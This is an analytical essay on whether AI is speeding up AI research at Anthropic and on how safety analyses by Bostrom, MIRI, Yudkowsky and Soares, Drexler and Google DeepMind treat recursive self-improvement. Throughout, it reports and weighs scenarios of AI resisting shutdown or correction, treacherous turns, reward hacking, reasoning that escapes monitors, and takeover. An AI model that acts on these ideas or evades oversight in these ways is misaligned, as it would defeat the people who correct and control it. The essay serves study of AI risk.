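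There are good reasons to doubt what people report about AI's effect on their work. METR once found that programmers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to show much about how close AI was to automating research. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

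### Choosing the next step

Research also takes judgement about what to try next. Anthropic tested its models' judgement on 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. Each model was given the session up to that point and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which was also given the outcome of the session, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 percent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

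Anthropic had picked moments when the researcher chose badly, so it also checked 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well. The models won only about 20 percent of those. If all decisions were of these two kinds, researchers would have to choose badly more than two thirds of the time for the model to be the better judge overall (0.64 × 0.68 + 0.20 × 0.32 ≈ 0.5). That seems unlikely for skilled researchers, though a model can be useful as a second opinion without being better overall.

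Anthropic doubts that a lack of judgement would hold progress back much. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Models are already good at this. The argument is reasonable for the next few years of similar work, but less so for a system that has to replace its own architecture, which may take an idea as important as the transformer.

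### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's records from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, and staff surveys. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also interviewed about fifteen employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

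Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is for "well-specified" tasks, which a program or another model can grade. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the team would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old pace.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well.

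The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. This may be because Anthropic's progress had been rather slow before late 2025, so some of the later increase was catching up.

Progress may instead have jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a reasonable view for someone who had seen only the public models. The unreleased models make it less plausible because their scores also lie above the old trend. When dprkay fitted a jump followed by a new trend to METR's graph, the new trend was still 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as the old one. So progress probably sped up, but perhaps by less than a factor of two for much of the year.

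METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors had played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

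Progress can also accelerate without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of it in three. Scores rose faster for a while, apparently because people had developed reasoning models, a new kind of model that works through a problem at length before answering. METR would need evidence from inside the company to rule out something similar in 2026.

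Readers cannot check whether it had such evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80 percent estimate. Anthropic said the details could help other developers accelerate. METR added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

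Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 had been more cautious. It put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two, but with less confidence than before because the company's most concrete tests were becoming too easy (Benzinga, 2026). Brinsa writes that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

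Outside tests face the same difficulty. Anthropic quotes METR as finding that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described METR's tests of public models, which also showed that skills relevant to AI research were improving quickly and had become harder to measure.

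### How much faster the researchers would have to be

A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the people doing the research, and Cotra (2026) works out how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the redacted version.

AI capability grows through better algorithms and larger training runs. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to improve more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Greenblatt estimates that larger training runs provide a third of normal progress. If they continue to contribute at their old pace, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast (⅓ + ⅔ × 2.5 = 2). Cotra suggests a factor of 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because it is uncertain how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

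Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and AI increases only the labour, making progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much labour. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so after several months researchers need even more help just to maintain the new pace. Allowing for this, one forecaster's guess for late 2026 is about ten times as much labour.

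Cotra uses a tenfold speedup to mean that researchers get as much done in a day as they once did in ten. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because large teams spend time on coordination and many tasks have to happen in order. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, Anthropic's staff estimated the gain from their best internal model at about 12 times on average. Cotra finds the agreement striking, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

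The next table applies the second and third steps of her argument to other estimates of the acceleration, on the assumption that larger training runs provide a third of normal progress. It omits her final adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress | Researchers' speed, if experiments don't increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.45 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
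| 1.7 | 2.05 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 4 | 16 |

None of these rates would have surprised METR. The first two are easily consistent with Kwa's estimate for the second quarter. The last would mean that Anthropic's researchers do more than three weeks' work in a day and a half.

The answer also depends heavily on how much labour matters. Greenblatt thinks labour exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 are possible. To double overall progress, researchers would have to be 3.7 times as fast with an exponent of 0.7, and 21 times as fast with an exponent of 0.3. Cotra makes a good argument that AI speeds up researchers much more than it speeds up progress, but her figure of 10 could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three in either direction, as she more or less says.

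### Whether research compute did part of the work

Cotra's calculation assumes that AI increased the researchers' labour while experimental compute stayed on its previous trend. Tadepalli thinks this is unlikely. If researchers have more ideas worth testing, each additional chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so the company has a strong reason to provide more.

He uses Greenblatt's formula for labour and compute. If the cost per unit of compute stays the same, the best response to an increase in research labour is to increase research compute by the same factor. When both rise tenfold, as in the earlier example, labour accounts for a 3.5-fold gain and compute for the remaining 2.8-fold gain. Labour therefore contributes 55 percent of the doublings and compute 45 percent.

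Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that METR's 80 percent splits into 44 percent for AI and 36 percent for research compute, with the other 20 percent still unexplained. METR had ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, which is a separate budget from research compute. One of the researchers it quoted said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute".

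Tadepalli infers the growth in compute from what would have been profitable. Anthropic would have had to buy more chips or take them from training and customers, and it may not have found enough at a constant price. But he calculates that AI's share returns to 80 percent only if the cost of an additional unit of compute rises about 2.5 times with each doubling of research compute. That is equivalent to Anthropic making less than a third of the most profitable adjustment. He would be surprised if a leading laboratory had been that slow to adjust.

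If he is right, researchers have also sped up less than Cotra thinks. With her equal weights for labour and experiments, algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast when both inputs rise 2.5-fold. Researchers would then need to be only 2.5 times as fast, rather than the 6.3 times her calculation required before her last adjustment.

The dispute is partly about what "due to AI" means. In Tadepalli's own account, the company buys the extra compute because AI has made its researchers more productive. Without AI, most of the acceleration would disappear, including the part he credits to compute. His argument therefore doesn't rule out METR's 80 percent figure if the question is what caused the acceleration.

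His division is the more useful one, though, for judging the future of the loop. Improvements in the models can increase research labour almost immediately, but additional chips have to be manufactured or diverted from other users. If more than a third of the acceleration depends on additional chips, the acceleration will slow when the company can no longer increase its research compute as fast as its labour. METR expected no bottleneck to prevent further acceleration within the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that judgement too.

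Better figures on compute could settle much of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories report how they allocate their compute, how much of their research is done by AI, and how well they oversee their agents. Monthly figures for experimental compute since early 2025 would show directly whether it grew as fast as Tadepalli's argument implies.

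### Forecasts that build on the doubling

METR's assessment quickly changed other people's forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted METR's estimates into a speed-up of 1.7 times due to AI alone (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). They put this about five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario from their group, the AI Futures Project. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

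All the forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow AI development. A company with such an AI would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. The forecasters also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group reached similar dates in several ways. A straight-line projection of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments, gives July or September 2027, depending on whether the group allows for uncertainty in its model's settings. Projecting Anthropic's figures on the share of research tasks that AI performs gives late 2027, and projecting the staff's estimates of their own productivity gives mid-2028. Among runs of the group's full model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the median date was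 February 2027. That median moved later when the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Most of them use data from Anthropic, and the group names METR's assessment as the biggest influence on its forecasts. If the true acceleration is 1.3, several of the methods are wrong at once. But the group was right to change its mind, because METR's finding was very improbable under its old model.

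Even the most optimistic figures that anyone at Anthropic has supplied do not clearly show a feedback loop that would keep accelerating AI development without more chips. The staff's estimates of the speedup rose from 4 times in March to 12 times in October. At the recent rate of about 29 points a year on Anthropic's index, the estimates tripled over roughly 17 points, which is growth of about 7 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the threshold for such a loop at 15 percent per point. The two polls differed too much for this comparison to be strong evidence.

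### What people still do

The evidence for an acceleration comes mainly from tasks with clear answers. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's warning that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. Research involves many such tasks. Brinsa points out that even when an experiment gives a clear result, the researcher still has the harder task of deciding what to do next, and that a series of quick experiments may produce nothing useful.

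At Anthropic, people still make most of the decisions about which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. The UK AI Security Institute also says that people still set research priorities. Chan and Huamani quote METR's understanding that AI cannot yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. But Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting that this could change soon.

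AI has automated more of the work on the scaffold, and on the other software used to train and run models, than on any of the other six components. Models write most of this code and can run a well-specified experiment on it from start to finish. People direct the work and review much of the result. At Anthropic, Claude now writes code faster than people can review it, so review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would predict.

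Work on the learning method, the training data and the weights is partly automated. AI agents test many more changes to training than people could, but people decide which changes go into a large run and what the run is for. The evidence is weakest for data. Models can write and check practice problems, but METR's published findings don't make clear how much of a leading model's training data is produced this way.

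Evaluation is also partly automated. Claude judges whether coding sessions succeeded and reviews every proposed change to Anthropic's code. Anthropic estimates that these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of Claude's website. People still write the scoring rules for research and decide whether to believe a surprising result.

AI has automated very little of hardware development or the choice of a model's goals. It has improved small parts of chip designs, but engineers check the changes and factories still take years to build. Anthropic writes that in its engineering work, people still need to supply the goal but no longer the method. Models now carry out much of the training that shapes what a successor will try to do, but the company's staff still decide what that should be.

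## Safety analyses that assume full self-improvement

Several influential analyses of AI risk assume a system that can redesign itself without anyone's help. Such a system would be far more capable than current ones. At Anthropic, for example, people still choose the goals and other companies still make the chips. Some of the analyses' conclusions depend on full self-improvement, but others would follow from a weaker assumption.

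### Bostrom's decisive advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that the default result of building a superintelligence could well be an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. He thought a superintelligent AI could have almost any final goal, and that with most goals it would try to survive and gain resources. The first such AI might also get a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that no one could stop it.

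The argument that an AI would seek survival and resources doesn't depend on self-improvement. According to LessWrong, Bostrom and Omohundro expected any recursively self-improving intelligence to share intermediate aims that help with almost any goal. But an AI that could never change its own code would also have a reason to stop people from switching it off.

Self-improvement affects whether one project gains a decisive advantage. Bostrom imagined a seed AI that becomes better at AI design than its programmers, improves itself rapidly, and so gains skills it lacked, such as hacking and persuasion. The size of its lead depends on how fast it improves. If the leading project is six months ahead of its nearest rival on the same path, and capability doubles every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as the rival. If capability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. Bostrom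 therefore thought that a takeoff lasting days would probably give one project a decisive advantage, and that one lasting decades probably wouldn't.

A large gain during a short lead would therefore be enough for his argument, whichever components it came from. In the earlier example, an AI that couldn't improve the parts that account for 5 percent of its cost could still become almost 20 times as efficient before it stalled. If its rivals made no progress in that time, it might win without designing a chip. An AI that could improve every component might still gain no such lead if the slowest ones took years to improve and its rivals kept up.

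### MIRI's research programme

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, concluded that researchers should work out how to make a smarter-than-human AI reliable before anyone builds one. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), divided the work into designing highly reliable agents, making their errors tolerable, and specifying what they should value. MIRI chose formal theory because little was known about how such systems would be built.

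MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six papers supporting the agenda. The one on Vingean reflection, or "reliable reasoning for self-improving agents", depends most directly on the premise, and work on this topic met the Löbian obstacle. Four others cover decision theory, uncertainty about logic, models of the world, and learning values, which are problems for any powerful agent, even one that can't change itself.

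The sixth paper is about *corrigibility*, the property of letting people correct an AI or shut it down. Making an AI corrigible is a problem even if the AI can't improve itself, but self-improvement makes it harder because a corrigible AI should also make any AIs it builds corrigible.

Even the work on Vingean reflection needs much less than an AI that can improve every part of its own design. The problem it studies arises as soon as an AI designs one successor that people can't check, whether or not that successor runs on better chips. If people could check every successor, they wouldn't have to rely on the AI's judgement. The work therefore depends more on the limits of human oversight than on how many components an AI can improve.

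MIRI's reasons for emphasising self-improvement are disputed. According to Soares and Bensinger, the institute found it a convenient argument around 2008 against people who thought that AI could never far exceed humans, or that economic growth would continue much as before. A commenter found this account misleading, because the institute had intended to build a seed AI itself. In 2011 Yudkowsky jokingly called the institute the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions".

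Both accounts could be true, but the commenter's helps explain the agenda. An organisation that plans to build a self-modifying AI has to ensure that the AI's goals survive redesign, whatever anyone else builds. Such an organisation is planning for full self-improvement as well as predicting it.

### Catastrophe before self-improvement

Soares's messy AI might invent something like deadly nanotechnology before it could improve itself much, so it would be catastrophic even if it couldn't improve every part of its own design. In 2022 he thought the main lesson of the previous decade was that people might "fumble their way" to such an AI.

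Soares still considered the argument from self-improvement sound. He called it conservative because it showed only that AI would eventually far surpass humans, which Go programs had already done in one game without redesigning themselves. He also saw a decent chance that self-improvement would be important early on, and expected a self-improving system to be even harder to align.

His view requires the AI to be brilliant at some dangerous technology, instead of at AI design, and to find a way to have that technology made. Laboratory work and testing could delay this, just as chip manufacturing could delay self-improvement. But the two routes need different skills, so a proof that AI could never improve its own learning method would not show that AI was safe.

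### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The central claim of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods, everyone will die. AI Frontiers' 2025 summary of the book presents loss of control as the outcome Yudkowsky and Soares expect by default. They call for a worldwide halt to the development of more capable AI.

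In *More Was Possible*, an Asterisk magazine review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Collier complained that the book hardly explained why an intelligence explosion would occur, although one was "load-bearing for everything that follows". Yudkowsky and Soares think rapid self-improvement is fairly likely, but they don't think their conclusion depends on it. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the book's online supplement, argues that AIs only have to keep getting better at predicting and steering the world until they surpass people, however long that takes.

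The book's own scenario supports them. In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, the novelist and alignment researcher Max Harms explains that the scenario was deliberately written so that its AIs can't improve themselves much until after humanity has lost control. A commenter on *More Was Possible* adds that the main AI, Sable, considers rapid self-improvement but decides to wait because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem. Gans and Salib described the same reason for restraint.

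Clara Collier later withdrew her strongest wording but maintained that the scenario needs "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human-level ability and earlier systems. She has a point, because the book's conclusion requires that methods which work on weaker AIs fail on the first one able to take over. Full self-improvement would be a reason to expect that failure, since an AI that had replaced its weights and learning method might have little in common with the system people had tested.

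Yudkowsky and Soares can still argue, without assuming self-improvement, that a more powerful AI has options that a weaker one lacks. An AI that has no chance of seizing power gains nothing by trying, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about what it would do with a real chance. Bostrom called a change of behaviour when that chance arrives a *treacherous turn*. It doesn't require any component of the AI to change, and *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), lists it separately from self-improvement. Assuming only that a more powerful AI has new options is enough to make the first attempt dangerous, but not to make failure as close to certain as the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book suggests.

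### Assuming the worst on purpose

An analyst can also adopt the premise without believing it. Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a cipher except the key, because a cipher that is safe against this attacker is also safe against one who knows less. Yudkowsky took the same kind of precaution when he advised assuming that an AI could manipulate its whole goal system.

One advantage of assuming full self-improvement is that the resulting safeguards don't rely on a weakness the AI might later remove. For example, many developers monitor an AI's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, notes that in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the AI's thoughts drift into something like a different language, and the guardrails no longer detect the bad thoughts. Monitoring may be useful until then, but someone who assumed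 full self-improvement would not rely on it permanently.

The premise also leads analysts to consider which properties survive redesign. Suppose engineers train an AI to accept being switched off, and the AI then trains a successor purely for high scores on coding tasks. Nothing in that training favours accepting shutdown, so the successor may not accept it. Engineers who expected the redesign would tell the AI to preserve the property and would test the successor for it.

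An AI that can repair everything else about itself may still protect a wrong goal, for the reasons Omohundro gave. Its designers would then have to get its goals right on what MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) calls the "first critical try".

A plan to fix mistakes later may not help, because a mistake can remove the ability to fix it. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* illustrates this with the Viking 1 lander on Mars. Engineers could send the lander software updates to correct problems, but a 1982 update accidentally overwrote the data the lander used to point its antenna. They never regained contact, so they couldn't correct the error. Similarly, people can correct an AI's goals only as long as the AI lets them.

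But full self-improvement isn't always the worst case, because an AI with fewer abilities can be more dangerous. This differs from cryptography, where an attacker is never more dangerous for knowing less about a cipher. An AI that could redesign itself and check the result perfectly would at least keep any good goals it started with, but one that couldn't check the result might lose them by accident. A safety analysis that covers only the perfect self-improver would miss this danger.

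### Claims that are hard to test

Superintelligent AI doesn't exist, so nobody can run experiments on it. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called the book's central thesis unproven, partly because they don't settle how hard alignment is or what will happen before the first superhuman AI.

Defenders reply that the lack of a decisive test is part of the danger. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, for example, contrasts failures that people can observe and learn from with a failure that "kills the observer". This is a fair reply about the final claim, but researchers can already test many of the steps towards it, such as whether models resist changes to their goals or cheat on their tests.

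Some of these predictions have been accurate. In the comments on *The Problem*, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, acknowledged that Yudkowsky and many others had predicted reward hacking, in which an AI gets a high score without doing the task as intended, years before it became a practical problem. Another commenter, citing Anthropic's figures for its 2025 models, thought reward hacking had since declined even as models became more capable. If safety methods keep working as AI improves, that should be evidence against the book's conclusion, but only weak evidence while no AI is able to take over.

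### The missing middle

Several critics think the period between human-level AI and AI that can redesign every part of itself could decide the outcome. That period seems hardly worth discussing if an AI can go straight from one to the other. *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, a forum post ("FOOM" is a nickname for a sudden takeoff), quotes William MacAskill's objection that the book jumps from current models to strong superintelligence. MacAskill would instead ask whether people can align an AI slightly below human level, then whether people and that AI together can align the next one, and so on.

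AIs of roughly human ability could do alignment research, help guard against stronger systems, and serve as research subjects. One commenter on *The Problem* thought three years with such AIs would make a takeover about a third as likely. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90 percent if governments don't intervene aggressively.

Yudkowsky answered with a story about raising a dragon in a city. Its owners can practise on it while it is small, but once it can burn the city down, their methods have to work the first time. That moment still comes if the dragon grows more slowly. Shlegeris agreed that there is such a moment, but objected that a change of circumstances doesn't by itself make failure likely; for example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

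Yudkowsky then sketched why he expected failure. He imagined that two dozen things change when AIs become able to take over, and that people fail to foresee six of them. If a third of their safety methods then stop working, he argued, everyone dies. Another commenter replied that people could design safeguards so that any one of them would be enough.

If six safeguards each have an independent two-thirds chance of continuing to work, the chance that all six work is 9 percent, and the chance that at least one works is 99.9 percent. Yudkowsky's conclusion follows if people need nearly all of them to work. But the 99.9 percent figure assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and an AI that learned to hide its intentions might defeat several monitors at once.

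Harms accepts that a long period with weaker AIs would help, but he sees it as practice on easier targets, not a second attempt at the hard one. Christiano, whom the forum post also quotes, agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but thinks they can learn from failures before then. Christiano's framing seems better. An analysis should cover how much people could learn in the middle period, even if its author expects that it won't be enough.

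### Physical limits and stronger opponents

Someone who assumes that an AI can improve its hardware can easily overlook how long manufacturing takes. *The Problem* does address delays. It compares a superintelligence to, at least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people and so do about two centuries of work a week. MIRI concedes that such a nation wouldn't develop technology 10,000 times as fast, because it would have to wait for tests.

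MIRI replies that smart designers need fewer tests. Software engineers try several versions a day, while people who design space probes plan carefully and run cheap simulations. A fast-thinking AI could plan and simulate every project this way. It might also prefer to work with microorganisms or tiny machines, which allow much faster experiments.

In this reply, MIRI gives good reasons why the share of work that can't be sped up could be small, but doesn't estimate it. By Amdahl's law, that share limits how much faster the whole project can go. Suppose a project takes people ten years, and 1 percent of that time goes on tests that can't be sped up. If everything else goes 10,000 times as fast, the project takes about five weeks. If the tests take 10 percent of the original time, it takes about a year, which might be long enough for someone to notice and intervene.

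A related problem is that someone can dismiss any safeguard by imagining an AI strong enough to defeat it. Shlegeris objected to a version of this argument based on the fact that safeguards must work when AIs can take over, but people can test them only when AIs can't. He argued that anyone making this argument must also explain why the safeguards would fail in that situation.

One defender did explain it, by asking readers to imagine a satellite with a switch between "Test Mode" and "Launch Mode". The two modes run substantially different code, and engineers may test the satellite only in the first and launch it only in the second. An AI that can tell whether it has a real opportunity to take over has such a switch. This is a much better argument than an appeal to superior intelligence, because it also suggests what would help, such as tests that the AI can't tell from a real opportunity,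 though he doubted that anyone could build them.

Objections to other safeguards could be equally specific about what the AI would need and how soon it could get it. For example, an AI able to build its own chip factories could escape a limit on its chips, but the limit might still constrain it until those factories were running.

### Three pictures of the same process

People disagree widely about how recursive self-improvement would turn out, as Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist and game theorist, saw at an AI safety event in October 2026. The organiser, FAR.AI, asked his working group to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed. Some members wanted better cybersecurity first. Others wanted a deep understanding of how to align advanced AI, or assurance that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes.

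Conitzer concluded that they were imagining different things. If the process doesn't simply fizzle out, he distinguishes three levels of outcome:

- A supercharged version of today's AI hacks systems and proves theorems with far more ease, but mostly stays in the digital world.
- AI acts directly in the physical world, controlling robots and building new factories, and people can still follow its reasoning.
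- AI understands the world in ways that people can't grasp. Asking them for feedback would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey.

Not all of these levels require the AI to improve every component. The first could come from better weights, training methods and scaffolds on existing chips. The second requires control over factories, so it comes closest to full self-improvement. The third concerns the AI's concepts, which might become incomprehensible through training alone, even if people still made all its hardware.

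Conitzer doesn't know how anyone could show which level to expect. He reads Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* as describing something below the third level and perhaps below the second, because it predicts that elections and long-term drug studies will still set the pace of ordinary life. Yudkowsky and Soares's story has hints of the third level, though the takeover in it uses methods that people can understand.

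The level also affects which precautions make sense. Better cybersecurity would help a great deal at the first level and much less at the third. Some researchers hope to hand alignment research over to AI as it surpasses them. Conitzer calls relying on this a "Hail Mary", because creating that AI would be the last alignment work people did themselves, and they don't yet know which outcome they are preparing for.

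### A game over who starts

People at the event also disagreed about whether the race to start self-improvement is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by going ahead although both would be better off if neither did. To find out, Conitzer built a simple game in which two players, such as companies or countries, each decide whether to start the process. Starting is worth 1 to the player who does it, and each process causes expected damage *d* to both players.

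If the damage adds up, each player ends with 1 − 2*d* when both start. When only one starts, that player gets 1 − *d* and the other gets −*d*. When neither starts, both get 0. Starting therefore changes a player's own result by 1 − *d*, whatever the other player does. Each will start if *d* is below 1, but if *d* is also above one half, both end up worse off than if neither had started. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma only when *d* is between one half and 1. Conitzer thinks most people at the event would put *d* well above 1.5, where starting harms even the player who does it.

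A second self-improvement process might add no danger, because self-improving AI might either always end in disaster or never do so. In that case, a player whose rival has already started might as well start too. Conitzer suspects that the truth lies between these extremes, so the next table adds a case in which the second process does half as much damage as the first.

| Damage from one process (*d*) | Second process adds the same damage | Adds half as much | Adds none |
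|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain | Both start and both gain |
| 0.75 | Prisoner's Dilemma | Prisoner's Dilemma | Both start and both gain |
| 1.5 | Neither starts | Each starts only if the other does | Each starts only if the other does |

Game theorists call the situation in the last two cells of the bottom row a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants who like candles and share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't, but if one does, the house is already at risk and the other might as well enjoy some too. He thinks they could both end up lighting candles out of habit if they had always lit tiny ones and the shop suddenly sold only huge ones. AI developers are similarly used to racing one another with less dangerous systems.

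People who expect different levels of outcome will put different values on *d*, so they may believe they are playing different games. The game affects what kind of agreement could work. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each side gains by secretly breaking a promise not to start, so the agreement needs penalties. In a Stag Hunt, neither side wants to start first, and it may be enough that each can verify the other hasn't started.

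## Safety analyses and company thresholds that assume partial self-improvement

AI companies and some analysts who study them mostly plan for a system that improves some of its components while others stay fixed or depend on people. This partial self-improvement is already happening, so companies can measure it and decide in advance how much should alarm them.

### Drexler's research services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that analysts of superintelligence usually imagined a single mind pursuing its own goals. He started instead from the research and development that produces AI systems and the tasks those systems perform for people, which he called services. Translating a document is a service, and so is each step of AI research, such as cleaning data or testing a new training method.

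As AI automates more of these steps, AI technology improves faster, and the better technology automates still more. This can happen without any system rewriting itself. For example, one service might design a better training method, engineers might use it to train a better chip-design service, and a third service might test the results.

Whether this counts as partial self-improvement depends on what the "self" is. Each service has access to only a few components, but Drexler expected automation to be "incremental yet potentially thorough", so all the services together might eventually improve every component. His model is therefore compatible with full self-improvement if the "self" is the whole laboratory. He denied only that a single agent would need access to every component.

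This makes a large difference to safety because people can restrict the information and resources each service receives, and have one service check another. Drexler also argued that oversight need not slow research down much, because people can guide and monitor it from outside its fastest loop. He treated applications that act in the world separately, as having their own risks.

He claimed that strongly self-modifying agents become less useful as they become easier to build. He expected the world to have superintelligent services already by the time anyone could easily build such an agent. But he acknowledged that those services could help someone build a dangerous one, and thought they would make the control problem easier without solving it.

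AI companies in 2026 only partly match Drexler's picture. Many agents, people and automated tests share the research, and no model redesigns itself alone. But companies now build much of their research around general-purpose agents, in which Drexler saw no compelling value. At Anthropic, the same model writes most of the code and reviews every proposed change, which weakens the checks that Drexler relied on. Two reviewers who each miss 10 percent of serious flaws would together miss about 1 percent if their errors were unrelated, but two copies of one model, with the same blind spots, might miss almost 10 percent.

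### The continuity assumption at Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AI that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It covers "some aspects of recursive improvement" but leaves goal drift and the new risks of superintelligence to later work. It also considers only capabilities that a model gains through gradient descent. The plan does not seem to cover a model that edits its own weights directly, as the Qwen model did in Fan and colleagues' experiment.

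Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle that would stop AI at the human level, and they find it plausible that automated research will start a "runaway positive feedback loop". Their plan allows for fast progress but assumes continuity, meaning that "there will not be large discontinuous jumps in general AI capabilities" while inputs such as compute and research effort grow fairly gradually. A developer can then test its safeguards on each generation of AI and prepare for the next few, without needing safeguards that would withstand an arbitrarily capable AI.

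Continuous progress of this kind does not guarantee any minimum time between gains in capability. Suppose that a tenfold rise in research effort always brings the same gain, and that a company retests its safeguards after each one. The company has two years between tests if effort takes two years to rise tenfold, but only a month if AI agents supply the extra effort in a month, even though progress is equally continuous in both cases. Shah and colleagues recognise this and respond that AI may have to take over more of the safety work.

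The assumption of partial self-improvement is weakest when AI becomes able to improve a component that had been fixed. In an earlier example, AI made 95 percent of a system a hundred times as efficient and left the other 5 percent unchanged, which made the whole system 16.8 times as efficient. If the AI then learned to improve the last 5 percent a hundredfold too, the whole system would become 100 times as efficient, a further sixfold gain. That gain would probably arrive in steps, but each step would be far larger than the recent trend suggested.

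Shah and colleagues propose a second line of defence in case training fails to produce an aligned model. The developer would treat the AI as an untrusted insider, monitor it and control its access, which means deliberately keeping some components fixed.

### Anthropic's test for "dramatic acceleration"

If progress is continuous, warning signs should appear before the worst dangers do, and companies have tried to specify those signs in advance. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold for automated AI research can be met in either of two ways. One is close to full automation, since it requires models that could replace all the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires only partial self-improvement. It has two conditions:

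- Anthropic observes or expects its models' overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect. The rate must also be double the fastest it has seen, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or compute, so that the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

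Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency normally each rise threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, the combined gain would be 81-fold.

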